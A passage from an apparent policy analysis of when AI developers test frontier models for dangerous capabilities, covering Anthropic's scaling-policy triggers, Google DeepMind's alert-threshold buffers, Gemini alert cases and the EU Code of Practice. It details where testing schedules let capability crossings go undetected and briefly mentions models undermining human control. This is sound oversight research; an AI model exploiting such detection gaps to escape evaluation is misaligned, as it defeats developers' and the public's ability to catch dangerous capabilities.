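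A *false-alarm budget* is the number of false alarms a maker will accept in a year. The maker chooses the most sensitive trigger that stays within it. With one reading per twelve-week cycle and a budget of one false alarm a year, the loose setting is too sensitive because it would produce about 1.2 false alarms a year, while the original setting fits the budget at 0.4. If the team would have stayed careful even with the loose setting, keeping to the budget costs about $1.3 million a year in lost gains.

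A false-alarm budget does not limit missed crossings, so a maker could meet it by switching off its probes. Smaller adjustments can also build up. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that exceptions added to security detection rules to suppress false alarms accumulate and persist. A maker that exempts some kind of result from its trigger should therefore give the exemption an expiry date.

False alarms are also hard to count when the full assessment is imperfect. After an alarm from the original probe and a clean assessment with *s* = 0.8, there is still a 5% chance that the system has crossed the threshold. If *s* has fallen to 0.5, the chance is 13%. Some of the alarms that count against the budget will therefore be true, and a careless team will record more true alarms as false.

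Telling people why an alarm was false may preserve their trust. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, advises that people who understand the reason for a false alarm usually respond just as well to the next warning. Training may also help, but the evidence is weak. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual and 46.9% afterwards.

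Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely include cases with known cancers in radiologists' work to measure how many they miss. An AI maker could do the same with a model it has trained to exceed the threshold, without telling the testers which model it is. Such tests would take assessment time, and a specially trained model may be easier to detect than one that crossed the threshold in ordinary use. But they would give the maker a baseline for *s*, so it could notice a decline before the team missed a real crossing.

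## Four times the compute or six months: Anthropic's testing rule from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has twice changed its rule on when to run a full assessment. The rule is part of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a set of voluntary commitments on catastrophic risks that took effect in September 2023. The first change gave testers more time between assessments, partly so that they could build better tests.

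Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes how the company applied the first version of the policy. Anthropic tested a new model once it reached four times the compute of the last one tested, either before release or midway through training. It also retested its most capable model every three months to catch gains from finetuning (further training of an already trained model). Anthropic (2023) had promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its models outgrew its safeguards, so a bad result could hold up either.

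Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the fourfold trigger and doubled the time limit. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), staff first ran a preliminary assessment, which is a kind of probe. They went on to a full assessment if the model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had one, which meant that at least one of two conditions held:

- Its effective compute had risen at least fourfold, judging by automated tests in risky fields.
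- Six months' worth of finetuning and other improvements, such as better prompts, had accumulated.

Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, could also order a full assessment at any time. The company aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month. If it could not show that the model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

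### The other early compute triggers

OpenAI chose a more sensitive event trigger. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for tests as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. It set no maximum time between tests. The testing team had to report to an internal safety group every month, but could do so without running a new full assessment.

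In its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of finetuning progress. Neither company explained why it chose its multiple, and both have since replaced these documents. Google DeepMind has issued three newer versions, the latest in April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

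| Rule | Event trigger: rise in effective compute | Calendar trigger | Yearly growth at which both fire together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4× | 3 months | 256× |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2×, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | None | – |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6× | 3 months | About 1,300× |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4× | 6 months | 16× |

### Why the rule joins a calendar to an event

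A fourfold rise in six months is a sixteenfold rise in a year. If effective compute grows more slowly than that, Anthropic's six-month limit is reached before compute has risen fourfold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example of ninefold yearly growth, threefold from more computing power and threefold from better algorithms. At that pace, a fourfold rise takes 7.6 months, which is longer than the six-month limit. OpenAI's doubling would take 3.8 months and Google DeepMind's sixfold rise 9.8 months.

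If progress became twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year, and the fourfold rule would require a test after only 3.8 months. That rule therefore protects the maker when growth is unexpectedly fast, while the six-month limit requires a test even if the compute measure misses the growth.

Under the earlier three-month limit, effective compute would have had to grow 256-fold a year for Anthropic's fourfold trigger to require a test before the deadline, and about 1,300-fold a year for Google DeepMind's sixfold trigger. If growth was smooth, both rules in practice meant a test every three months.

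Real growth comes in jumps, because a new model can bring a fourfold rise all at once. Suppose such events arrive at random, four months apart on average. The chance that none has arrived after *t* months is then e^(−*t*/4). After six months it is e^(−1.5), or 22%, and in those cases the calendar fires. The mean interval between assessments is the area under the same curve up to the limit:

4 × (1 − e^(−6/4)) = 3.1 months

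A three-month limit would trigger 47% of tests, and the mean interval between tests would be 2.1 months. Doubling the limit to six months therefore lengthens the mean interval by only about half.

A maker could also run the same number of assessments on a fixed schedule, one every 3.1 months. A crossing unrelated to compute would then go undetected for about 1.6 months on average. Under the whichever-comes-first rule, the average would be about 2.3 months, because the crossing is more likely to fall in one of the long gaps. But if a jump in compute causes the crossing, the rule requires an assessment at once. On these assumptions, the whichever-comes-first rule has a shorter average delay than the fixed schedule if at least a third of crossings come with a compute jump that the trigger can detect. A system that learns mainly through memory and tools may not meet that condition.

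### What effective compute leaves out

Anthropic's 2024 policy defines effective compute by performance. A model's effective compute has risen fourfold if it does as well on relevant tasks as the baseline model would have with four times the training compute. Anthropic planned to track this during pretraining, the long first stage of training, on a weighted mix of datasets in fields such as coding and science. It called the method an open research question and said it might switch to a different measure. Google DeepMind combined model size, dataset size, algorithms and compute into a single figure, and roughly estimated that a sixfold rise in that figure corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

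Both definitions describe the results of training, so a trigger based on them would have missed the gains Claude Opus 4.6 made from a search tool and Harvey's agents made from reorganised notes.

Anthropic recognised the gap but had no more precise way to measure gains from finetuning, prompting and agent software, so its policy counts them in calendar time. This is a crude substitute because it sets the same testing interval for a system that reorganises its memory every night and for one that has received a single better prompt.

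Suppose a new tool pushes a system over the threshold one week after a full assessment. The six-month limit would not require another test for 25 weeks, and on the illustrative figures that delay would cost $250 million. If a test costs $1 million and has a 0.8 probability of detecting a crossing, the maker should test straight away when the chance that the tool has caused one is at least $1 million / (0.8 × $250 million), or 0.5%. Under the 2024 rule, only the responsible scaling officer could have triggered that early test, at their discretion.

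A better event trigger for a learning system would be a set rise in its score on automated tests of the whole system, including its memory and tools. The maker could express that rise as the extra training compute a model without those tools would need to reach the same score, which would put tools and training on one scale. In 2024 Anthropic described combining them this way as a continuing research problem.

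OpenAI also expected gains without new compute. Its 2023 framework includes an invented scenario in which testers discover a much more effective prompting technique and conclude that a model will reach "critical" hacking ability within six months.

### Whether frequent tests crowded out better ones

Anthropic says in the policy's changelog that the three-month cadence forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. The claim is plausible because a team with a deadline every three months has good reason to choose question-and-answer sets, which Anthropic found are quick to write and run but may reflect real-world risk poorly. Trials that compare people using the model with people using a search engine give more information about misuse, but they take a long time and need enough participants and good expert baselines. Realistic environments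 for testing agents require a lot of engineering.

A six-month schedule also takes less staff time. If each full assessment takes a month, a three-month schedule fills four months of the year and a six-month schedule fills two. If compute increases at random times also trigger assessments, the totals would be about 5.7 and 3.9 months.

In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month limit, and that the extra days had let teams improve their elicitation. Some evaluations still left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer the policy required. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

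On the illustrative figures, finishing late was probably worthwhile. Leaving a crossing undetected for three more days costs about $4.3 million, while finding it at this assessment instead of the next one, three months later, saves $130 million. The delay was worthwhile if it raised the probability of detection by at least about three percentage points.

Permanently doubling the interval between tests requires a much larger improvement in the tests. If misses are independent and a maker's quick tests find half of all crossings, the better tests must find 80% to keep the average delay the same. If the quick tests find 30%, the better ones must find 52%. If the quick tests already find more than two-thirds, even perfect tests cannot make up for the longer interval.

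The case for a longer interval is stronger when the tests all miss the same crossings. If the current tests can never find half of all crossings, testing every 26 weeks instead of every 13 adds about 3.3 weeks to the average delay. The maker gains more than it loses if the time saved lets it redesign its tests more than 13 weeks sooner.

On these figures, the savings alone don't justify the change. With perfect tests, testing every 26 weeks instead of every 13 saves about $4 million in assessments per crossing but adds about $69 million in harm. A second testing team would be far cheaper, so the argument for the change depends on qualified testers being too scarce to hire.

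All the evidence that testing displaced research comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in a looser rule and gave no figures for staff time or for improvement in its tests. Its admission that some tests lacked basic elicitation makes the account more credible, because it was embarrassing to disclose. But the longer interval did not solve the problem of inconclusive tests. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but warned that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Models had also improved a great deal by then, so testers might have been even worse off under the old schedule.

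### From compute multiples to Risk Reports

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the fourfold trigger (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.0, 2026). The company instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models' capabilities, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as current.

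Version 3.4 also requires an analysis of an individual model between reports in two situations:

- Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it determines is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public.
- Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those models, either by acting against its developers' intentions in high-stakes work or by automating research. It then has 30 days to publish the analysis.

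Both triggers depend on a judgement that the company has already made. Staff can use a compute multiple to decide when to test a model without knowing whether it is dangerous. But by the time they have determined that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, they have already done much of the work that a trigger is supposed to prompt.

The 30-day limit also does not restrict how long detection can take. If an internal model crosses a threshold and staff take ten weeks to recognise the greater risk, the analysis may come out more than fourteen weeks after the crossing. If they never recognise it, the 30 days never begin. Anthropic must at least count any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research as posing such risks, a criterion that is easier to check from the facts.

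Anthropic also changed which models it compares a new release with. In February, it used those in its latest Risk Report. By July, it used any model whose risks it had analysed publicly, including in a system card, the document that companies publish alongside a new model. This avoids repeating the same analysis for similar models, but small gains over several releases could add up to a large one without any single model being "significantly more capable". The next regular Risk Report limits how long that can continue.

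That makes the regular schedule the main protection against a change nobody has noticed. Since July, a report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. With six months between reports, the latest one could therefore describe a situation seven months old by the time the next one appears. The policy requires each report to include results from capability evaluations but sets no date for the tests.

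Anthropic wants Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards and to remain useful for several months. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Such a change would shorten a report's useful life. A compute trigger is one way to prompt a new test when scale changes.

### Why Anthropic gave up the fixed commitments

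Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keep its own models' risks acceptable, whatever other developers did. Its main argument for changing this is that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, those others would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to unilaterally.

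A critic can answer that Anthropic (2023) itself warned against a "race to the bottom" in a footnote about when to relax safeguards, and wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours". Anthropic also concedes in the 2026 policy that the situation it describes, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, had not yet arisen. And if every developer waits for the others, none will pause, which a unilateral promise was meant to prevent.

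Anthropic responds with two conditional promises. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic would lose less by pausing alone under these conditions, but it expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether they apply. In the most likely case, where several companies have similarly capable models and some have weak safeguards, neither promise requires a delay.

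The threshold has also changed. Version 3.0 treated a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic said readers had found this wording ambiguous, and clarified it in April. It revised the threshold again in July, acknowledging that it had been difficult to define in practice. Testers have trouble comparing assessments when the definition of a crossing changes twice in five months.

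The competition argument gives a company some reason not to promise a unilateral pause, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic had to drop the compute trigger. A full assessment costs very little compared with halting development, and a company can test at every fourfold rise without falling behind its competitors. Anthropic's doubts about fixed tests are more relevant. It says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and prefers to make a broad argument about risk. But a compute multiple only determines when to test, so a company could keep it as the trigger and still present its findings in a Risk Report.

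### What a test is worth without a promise to pause

Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic would have to meet a higher standard of safeguards if a model crossed a threshold. If it could not do so immediately, it would use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some responses. If those failed too, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was strong enough.

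Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic still plans specific safeguards for each threshold a model might cross. For example, if a model can help develop new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses. If it justifies going ahead mainly by comparing itself with competitors, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider a pause even where its promises do not require one, so someone has to decide each time whether the finding is serious enough.

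That discretion can enter the earlier rule for an early test as a probability. Let *a* be the chance that the company responds to a discovered crossing in a way that stops the harm. An early test is then worth running when

*p* × *s* × *a* × *L* > *C*

with *p* (the chance of a crossing), *L* (the harm avoided) and *C* (the cost of the test) as before. Twelve weeks before the next scheduled assessment, with *s* at 0.8, the bar for an early test is about 1% if the company always responds. If it responds to only one finding in four, the bar rises to 4.2%, and the best fixed interval with a perfect test doubles from about 4.5 weeks to 8.9. A company that is less likely to act on bad news has less reason to look for it.

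This calculation counts only the company's own response. A published Risk Report also informs governments, customers and competitors, who may act even if the company does not. Their response could make a test worth far more to the public than to the company that pays for it, which is an argument for letting someone else set the interval between tests.

A binding promise to pause can also make tests less reliable. If a positive result would halt a product worth billions of dollars, managers have a strong reason to prefer a test that finds nothing, or to dispute whether the model has crossed the threshold. Removing the automatic pause could make people more willing to report a crossing, and Anthropic now says it will acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. In 2024, however, Anthropic argued that specifying in advance which results were intolerable helped prevent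 commercial pressure from weakening its standards. No public evidence shows which effect is larger.

Recent events show that Anthropic will sometimes hold models back even when no binding promise requires it. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up with development. This is narrower than a pause in development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he wants it to slow down.

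The pause raises any reasonable estimate of *a* for public releases. It is weaker evidence about models in internal use, because a company can stop releasing new models and still use them for its own research. An undetected crossing in such a model could continue to do harm until staff made the determination that starts the 30-day limit, or until the next Risk Report.

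## Alerting before the threshold is reached: Google DeepMind's safety buffer

Even a perfect full assessment finds a crossing only after it has happened. If a system crosses its threshold the day after a clean test, it stays unprotected until the next test, and then until the maker has added safeguards. A safety buffer is meant to cover both delays. The maker picks a level well below the capability threshold and starts preparing safeguards once the system reaches that lower level.

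Google DeepMind has planned its tests around a safety buffer since 2024. Its current rules are in version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026.

### From a training run to an alert

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels" and its full assessment a "critical capability assessment". It runs one before the first external release of a new model, though it can skip this for small, low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions of the same model, Google describes a sequence of checks:

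1. After a post-training run (further training that turns a raw model into a usable one), staff check whether the new version's capabilities have changed materially. They look at its origins, its size and its scores on general benchmarks.
2. They may also run light versions of their "early warning evaluations", including automated benchmarks, to confirm that the model is still below the threshold.
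3. They run another full assessment if the version is materially more capable and they believe the gain could undermine their reasons for accepting the model's risks.
4. In the full assessment, they run early warning evaluations built around specific threats. They try to give the model the tools and computing budget that people are likely to use with it.
5. They compare the results with an alert threshold, which should flag a critical level that the model may reach before the next full assessment.

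The change check and the light evaluations are probes in the sense used so far. For example, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how staff ran the full set of tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks on an earlier version of the model. The final version showed no material change in capability, and staff found no reason in a limited round of extra tests to repeat the full set.

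Staff compare each version with the last one that had a full assessment, so many small gains will eventually count as a large one. But they normally make this comparison after a training run, so they can miss gains from memories and new tools. Testing with tools the system is likely to use covers some of those gains in advance, but not unforeseen ones.

Version 3.1 also sets no maximum time between full assessments, whereas the 2024 version aimed for one after every three months of finetuning or every sixfold increase in effective compute. An alert threshold must be low enough to allow for capability growth before the next assessment, so outsiders cannot judge whether it is without knowing when that assessment will be.

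### What happens after an alert

When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff estimate how close it is to the critical level and write a response plan. Most plans focus on safeguards, such as safety training, monitoring for misuse and better protection against theft of the model's weights. If the model has reached the critical level, Google DeepMind must also have a safety case before releasing it externally. A safety case is a reasoned argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

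In version 2.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind (2025) listed a stronger response: a plan could put deployment or further development on hold if the available safeguards were not sufficient. Version 3.1 describes response plans without mentioning a hold, although an external release still needs internal approval. Version 3.1 also allows staff to move the alert threshold if they judge that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level.

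Version 3.1 also adds "tracked capability levels" for harm that would be significant but not severe. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025; updated April 2026) describes them as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. One level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google DeepMind cannot rule out that they would significantly undermine human control.

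Reaching an alert threshold means a critical level may be near, while reaching a tracked level itself calls for safeguards. Google DeepMind defines alert thresholds only for critical levels, so a model could pass a tracked level between assessments without an earlier alert. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at the think tank GovAI welcomes the new levels but points out that the framework does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far the tracked level for weapons is below the critical one.

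### How wide the buffer needs to be

Google DeepMind does not give sizes for its current buffers, but the growth a buffer must cover is easy to calculate if capability is measured in doublings of effective compute. The hardest case is a system that was just below the alert level at its last test, because its maker will not react until the next test and then needs time to put safeguards in place. Let *h* be the number of months between tests plus the number needed to put safeguards in place. If the system's capability grows by *g* doublings a month on average, the buffer must cover *gh* doublings of expected growth.

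It also needs a margin for faster growth than expected. Let σ be the standard deviation of growth in one month. If the months are independent, fast ones partly cancel slow ones, and the spread over *h* months is σ√*h*. A normally distributed quantity exceeds its average by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time, so a maker that accepts a 5% risk of overshoot needs a margin of 1.645σ√*h*. Finally, the maker adds an allowance, *e*, for capability that the test failed to draw out:

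buffer = *gh* + 1.645σ√*h* + *e*

Suppose effective compute doubles every four months, tests are three months apart and safeguards take one month. Let σ be 0.3 doublings and *e* be 0.5.

- Expected growth over four months is 0.25 × 4, or 1 doubling.
- The margin for faster growth is 1.645 × 0.3 × √4, or 0.99 doublings.
- With the 0.5 for elicitation, the buffer comes to about 2.5 doublings.

That is a factor of about 5.7, so the alert level is near one-sixth of the threshold. To use this result, the maker has to convert it into test scores. If past models gained four points on a hacking test with each doubling of compute (another invented figure), the alert would go ten points below the score that marks the threshold. Google DeepMind's glossary says it sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than critical levels. A ten-point gap may look marginal, but it represents a large difference in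 compute, nearly sixfold.

The 5% risk applies to a system that scored just below the alert level at its last test. Most systems will have scored further below it, and the average risk across all systems is under 2%. But a one-month response is optimistic. If the assessment takes four weeks and new safeguards take another three, the buffer has to be 2.7 doublings.

### Rarer tests need wider buffers

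The table uses the same illustrative figures and varies only the time between tests. The last column shows how long before the crossing the safeguards would be ready if growth were average and the test understated the system's capability by half a doubling, the full margin allowed for.

| Months between tests | Expected growth (doublings) | Margin for faster growth | Total buffer, with 0.5 for elicitation | Alert level as a share of the threshold | Months that safeguards are early |
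|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.7 | About 1/3 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 2.5 | About 1/6 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 1.75 | 1.31 | 3.6 | About 1/12 | 8.2 |
| 12 | 3.25 | 1.78 | 5.5 | About 1/46 | 13.1 |

With yearly tests, the maker would typically have safeguards in place more than a year before it needed them. During that time, legitimate users would face blocked answers and identity checks.

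A wider buffer also catches more systems that are not about to cross the threshold. If a company's models were evenly spaced over the doublings below the threshold, the buffer for six-month tests would catch 43% more of them than the buffer for three-month tests. Even a well-chosen buffer produces many alerts that look false afterwards, because when a system is exactly at the alert level, the company could safely wait for the next test 19 times out of 20. Staff who see many such alerts may start to take them less seriously.

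The choice of 5% also implies a cost for safeguards. Suppose a system is exactly at the alert level and the maker waits three months for the next test. On average, the system will spend about 0.12 weeks over the threshold before safeguards are ready, which costs $1.2 million at the illustrative $10 million a week. Waiting also saves three months of safeguards, so a 5% risk is about right if safeguards cost $0.4 million a month in staff time and lost business. If they cost less, the maker should set the alert lower.

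At that price, a maker could save money by testing every six months instead of every three. It would spend $2 million a year less on full assessments, while the earlier safeguards would add a one-time cost of about $1.1 million. So a wide buffer can replace some tests when safeguards are cheap, but the maker then depends more on its forecast of growth.

Google DeepMind allows alert thresholds to be moved, and the formula also shows when this is safe. If careful follow-up work shows that the tests had already drawn out everything the model could do, the maker can drop the half-doubling allowance and raise the threshold by the same amount. Without such evidence, raising the threshold by half a doubling increases the risk of overshoot from 5% to 21%, and raising it by a full doubling increases the risk to 51%.

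### The sixfold buffers of 2023 and 2024

Two companies once published a size for their buffers, and both chose a factor of six, or 2.6 doublings. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework made the buffer equal to the gap between tests. The company wanted alert evaluations that it could confidently expect a model to pass before coming within sixfold effective compute, or three months of finetuning, of a critical level. A model that just missed the alert could therefore be at the critical level by the next test, which left no time to respond. If safeguards were not ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold, or add protocols such as more precise tests.

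Anthropic adopted its sixfold buffer in 2023 and dropped it in October 2024. It explained that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer confidently, and that specific methods can go out of date. Under the new policy, Anthropic was instead to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect a model's performance on the same tasks.

On the illustrative figures, a sixfold buffer suits three-month tests well, with a 3.5% risk of overshoot. Anthropic gave up its fixed buffer in the same update in which it adopted a six-month schedule. On that schedule, a sixfold buffer would carry a 34% risk, and a maker would need a larger, twelvefold buffer to keep the risk at 5%.

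Its reason for doing so was still serious. Nobody has published a measurement of σ for a hazardous capability, and if it were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the illustrative buffer would have to be elevenfold. A precise-looking figure could give staff false confidence. But uncertainty about the size is a reason for a wider buffer, and even a rough number lets a company tell when it has fallen short. With only informal estimates, Anthropic would have had more trouble noticing that some of its first-year tests were not designed to establish the buffer.

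### What faster progress does to an unchanged buffer

The illustrative growth rate, one doubling every four months, is close to published estimates for new models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how long better algorithms take to halve the compute needed for a given performance: 6, 7½ and 8 months. If higher spending also triples training compute every year, as in Anthropic's example of ninefold growth, effective compute doubles every 3.3 to 3.9 months.

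Those estimates leave out much of what happens after the initial training. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways to improve finished models without expensive retraining, such as tools and better prompts. They expressed each gain as the extra training compute needed to match it. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. A fivefold increase is 2.3 doublings, so one such technique could use up nearly all of the illustrative buffer.

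*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a newer comparison. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining. But GPT-4o had a capability score of 127, while o3 scored 149. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success on tasks, accounts for much of the difference.

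*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the evidence is hard for outsiders to check.

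If progress is twice as fast, there are twice as many doublings in the same time. The next table shows the risk of overshoot if a maker keeps a buffer sized for the old rate.

| Growth compared with the forecast | Risk with three-month tests | Risk with six-month tests |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 5% | 5% |
| 1.3 times | 13% | 16% |
| Twice | 51% | 71% |
| 3 times | 95% | More than 99% |

A maker that discovers the growth rate has doubled can widen the buffer to 3.5 doublings, which puts the alert near one-eleventh of the threshold, or keep the old buffer and test about every six weeks. Google DeepMind's framework lets staff adjust alert thresholds or test more often if the rate of progress suggests that the buffer is too small. It does not require either change or specify how much acceleration would justify one.

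Some data show much larger accelerations. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that developers use the measure in shared safety standards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the losses for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times faster. If hazardous capabilities had accelerated as much, average growth would use up the illustrative buffer in about six weeks.

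There are good reasons not to size a buffer on that number. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indexes show no such break. METR researchers hypothesise that models differ in how well they use additional output. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong commenter gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the fast decline may not last. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz also reports a concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though he doubts it.

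Pretraining loss can also mislead in the other direction. Mowshowitz notes that it hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. A maker that used loss as its event trigger would have seen little reason to retest. Kaplan (2026) makes the same point about reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he considers loss as a basis for limits on AI development.

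The right growth rate also depends on the hazard. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trends to four measures of capability. On three, which focus on mathematics and programming, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts at a task and no outside tools, showed no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that progress may be fastest where a computer can check the answers, because those tasks suit reinforcement learning. A buffer for hacking, where a program can often check whether an attack worked, may therefore need a higher growth rate than one for biological weapons.

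All these rates compare one model with the next. No comparable public figure exists for a single system that keeps learning after release. Its developer would have to estimate *g* and σ from the system's own record, for instance by running the same hazard probe on every version and measuring the trend.

Google DeepMind has a critical level for AI that substantially accelerates AI development. Version 2.0 gave twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, but version 3.1 gives no figure. If a model reached this level, the company's other buffers could be too small, because every hazardous capability might grow faster than forecast. Staff should therefore recalculate the buffers for hacking and weapons as well when there is an alert for AI research.

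No buffer based on trends can reliably absorb a sudden jump. The formula treats growth as many small steps whose ups and downs partly cancel, but Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance as well as a faster trend. A technique worth a twentyfold increase in compute adds 4.3 doublings on the day the maker switches it on, more than the illustrative buffer for either three-month or six-month tests. A buffer wide enough to absorb every jump of that kind would put almost all the maker's models on alert. It is better to test the system with the new technique before users get it.

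### What happened when Gemini models set off alerts

Google DeepMind's Gemini models have reached alert thresholds for two hazards. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first to reach the alert threshold for hacking, followed by Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro. Each time, Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, but it has continued to apply safeguards as a precaution. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

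The buffer served its main purpose here, because the company was applying safeguards before any model reached the critical level. But once four models have set off the same alert, another alert gives staff no new information. They need a finer measure of how far a model is from the critical level, which the published test results do not provide. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in an older set but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. A model could improve a great deal between those two levels of difficulty without much change in either score. Counting the steps a model completes in the newer challenges would give staff a better idea of how much of the buffer is left.

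The second hazard was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold, and at first the company could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level too. Further analysis showed that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro, a later model, did not reach the alert threshold, even though it did better than Deep Think on a set of biology questions and did not differ significantly from it on a test of virology troubleshooting.

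The threshold had changed between the two models. Under version 2.0 of the framework, a model reached the critical level if it gave significant help with scientific protocols and thereby substantially increased a poorly resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Under the version that applied to Gemini 3 Pro, a model reaches it if it adds to the expected harm at a severe scale in specific scenarios. Google DeepMind considers this a better guide to real-world harm. Its experts found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved time and generally didn't provide the detail or novelty that an attacker would need. This finding is a reasonable argument for considering more than quiz scores.

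Google DeepMind published neither the old alert threshold nor the new one, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from a better definition and how much from a narrower buffer. The company kept its safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro in place anyway. The new threshold will matter more for a later model, if staff wait for an alert before strengthening those safeguards.

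## Light tests that lead to full ones: the European Union's Code of Practice

Google DeepMind sets no date for its next full assessment. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows at most six months between full assessments of each company's most capable models, and it lists changes that call for a new assessment sooner.

Companies sign the Code voluntarily, but the law behind it, the AI Act, is binding. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signing brings a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators treat a company that follows the Code as complying with the Act. The Code's Safety and Security Chapter, published in July 2025, covers models that could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would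 apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which also reproduces the text. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the Code, xAI has signed only this chapter, and Meta has declined.

### From a light test to a full assessment

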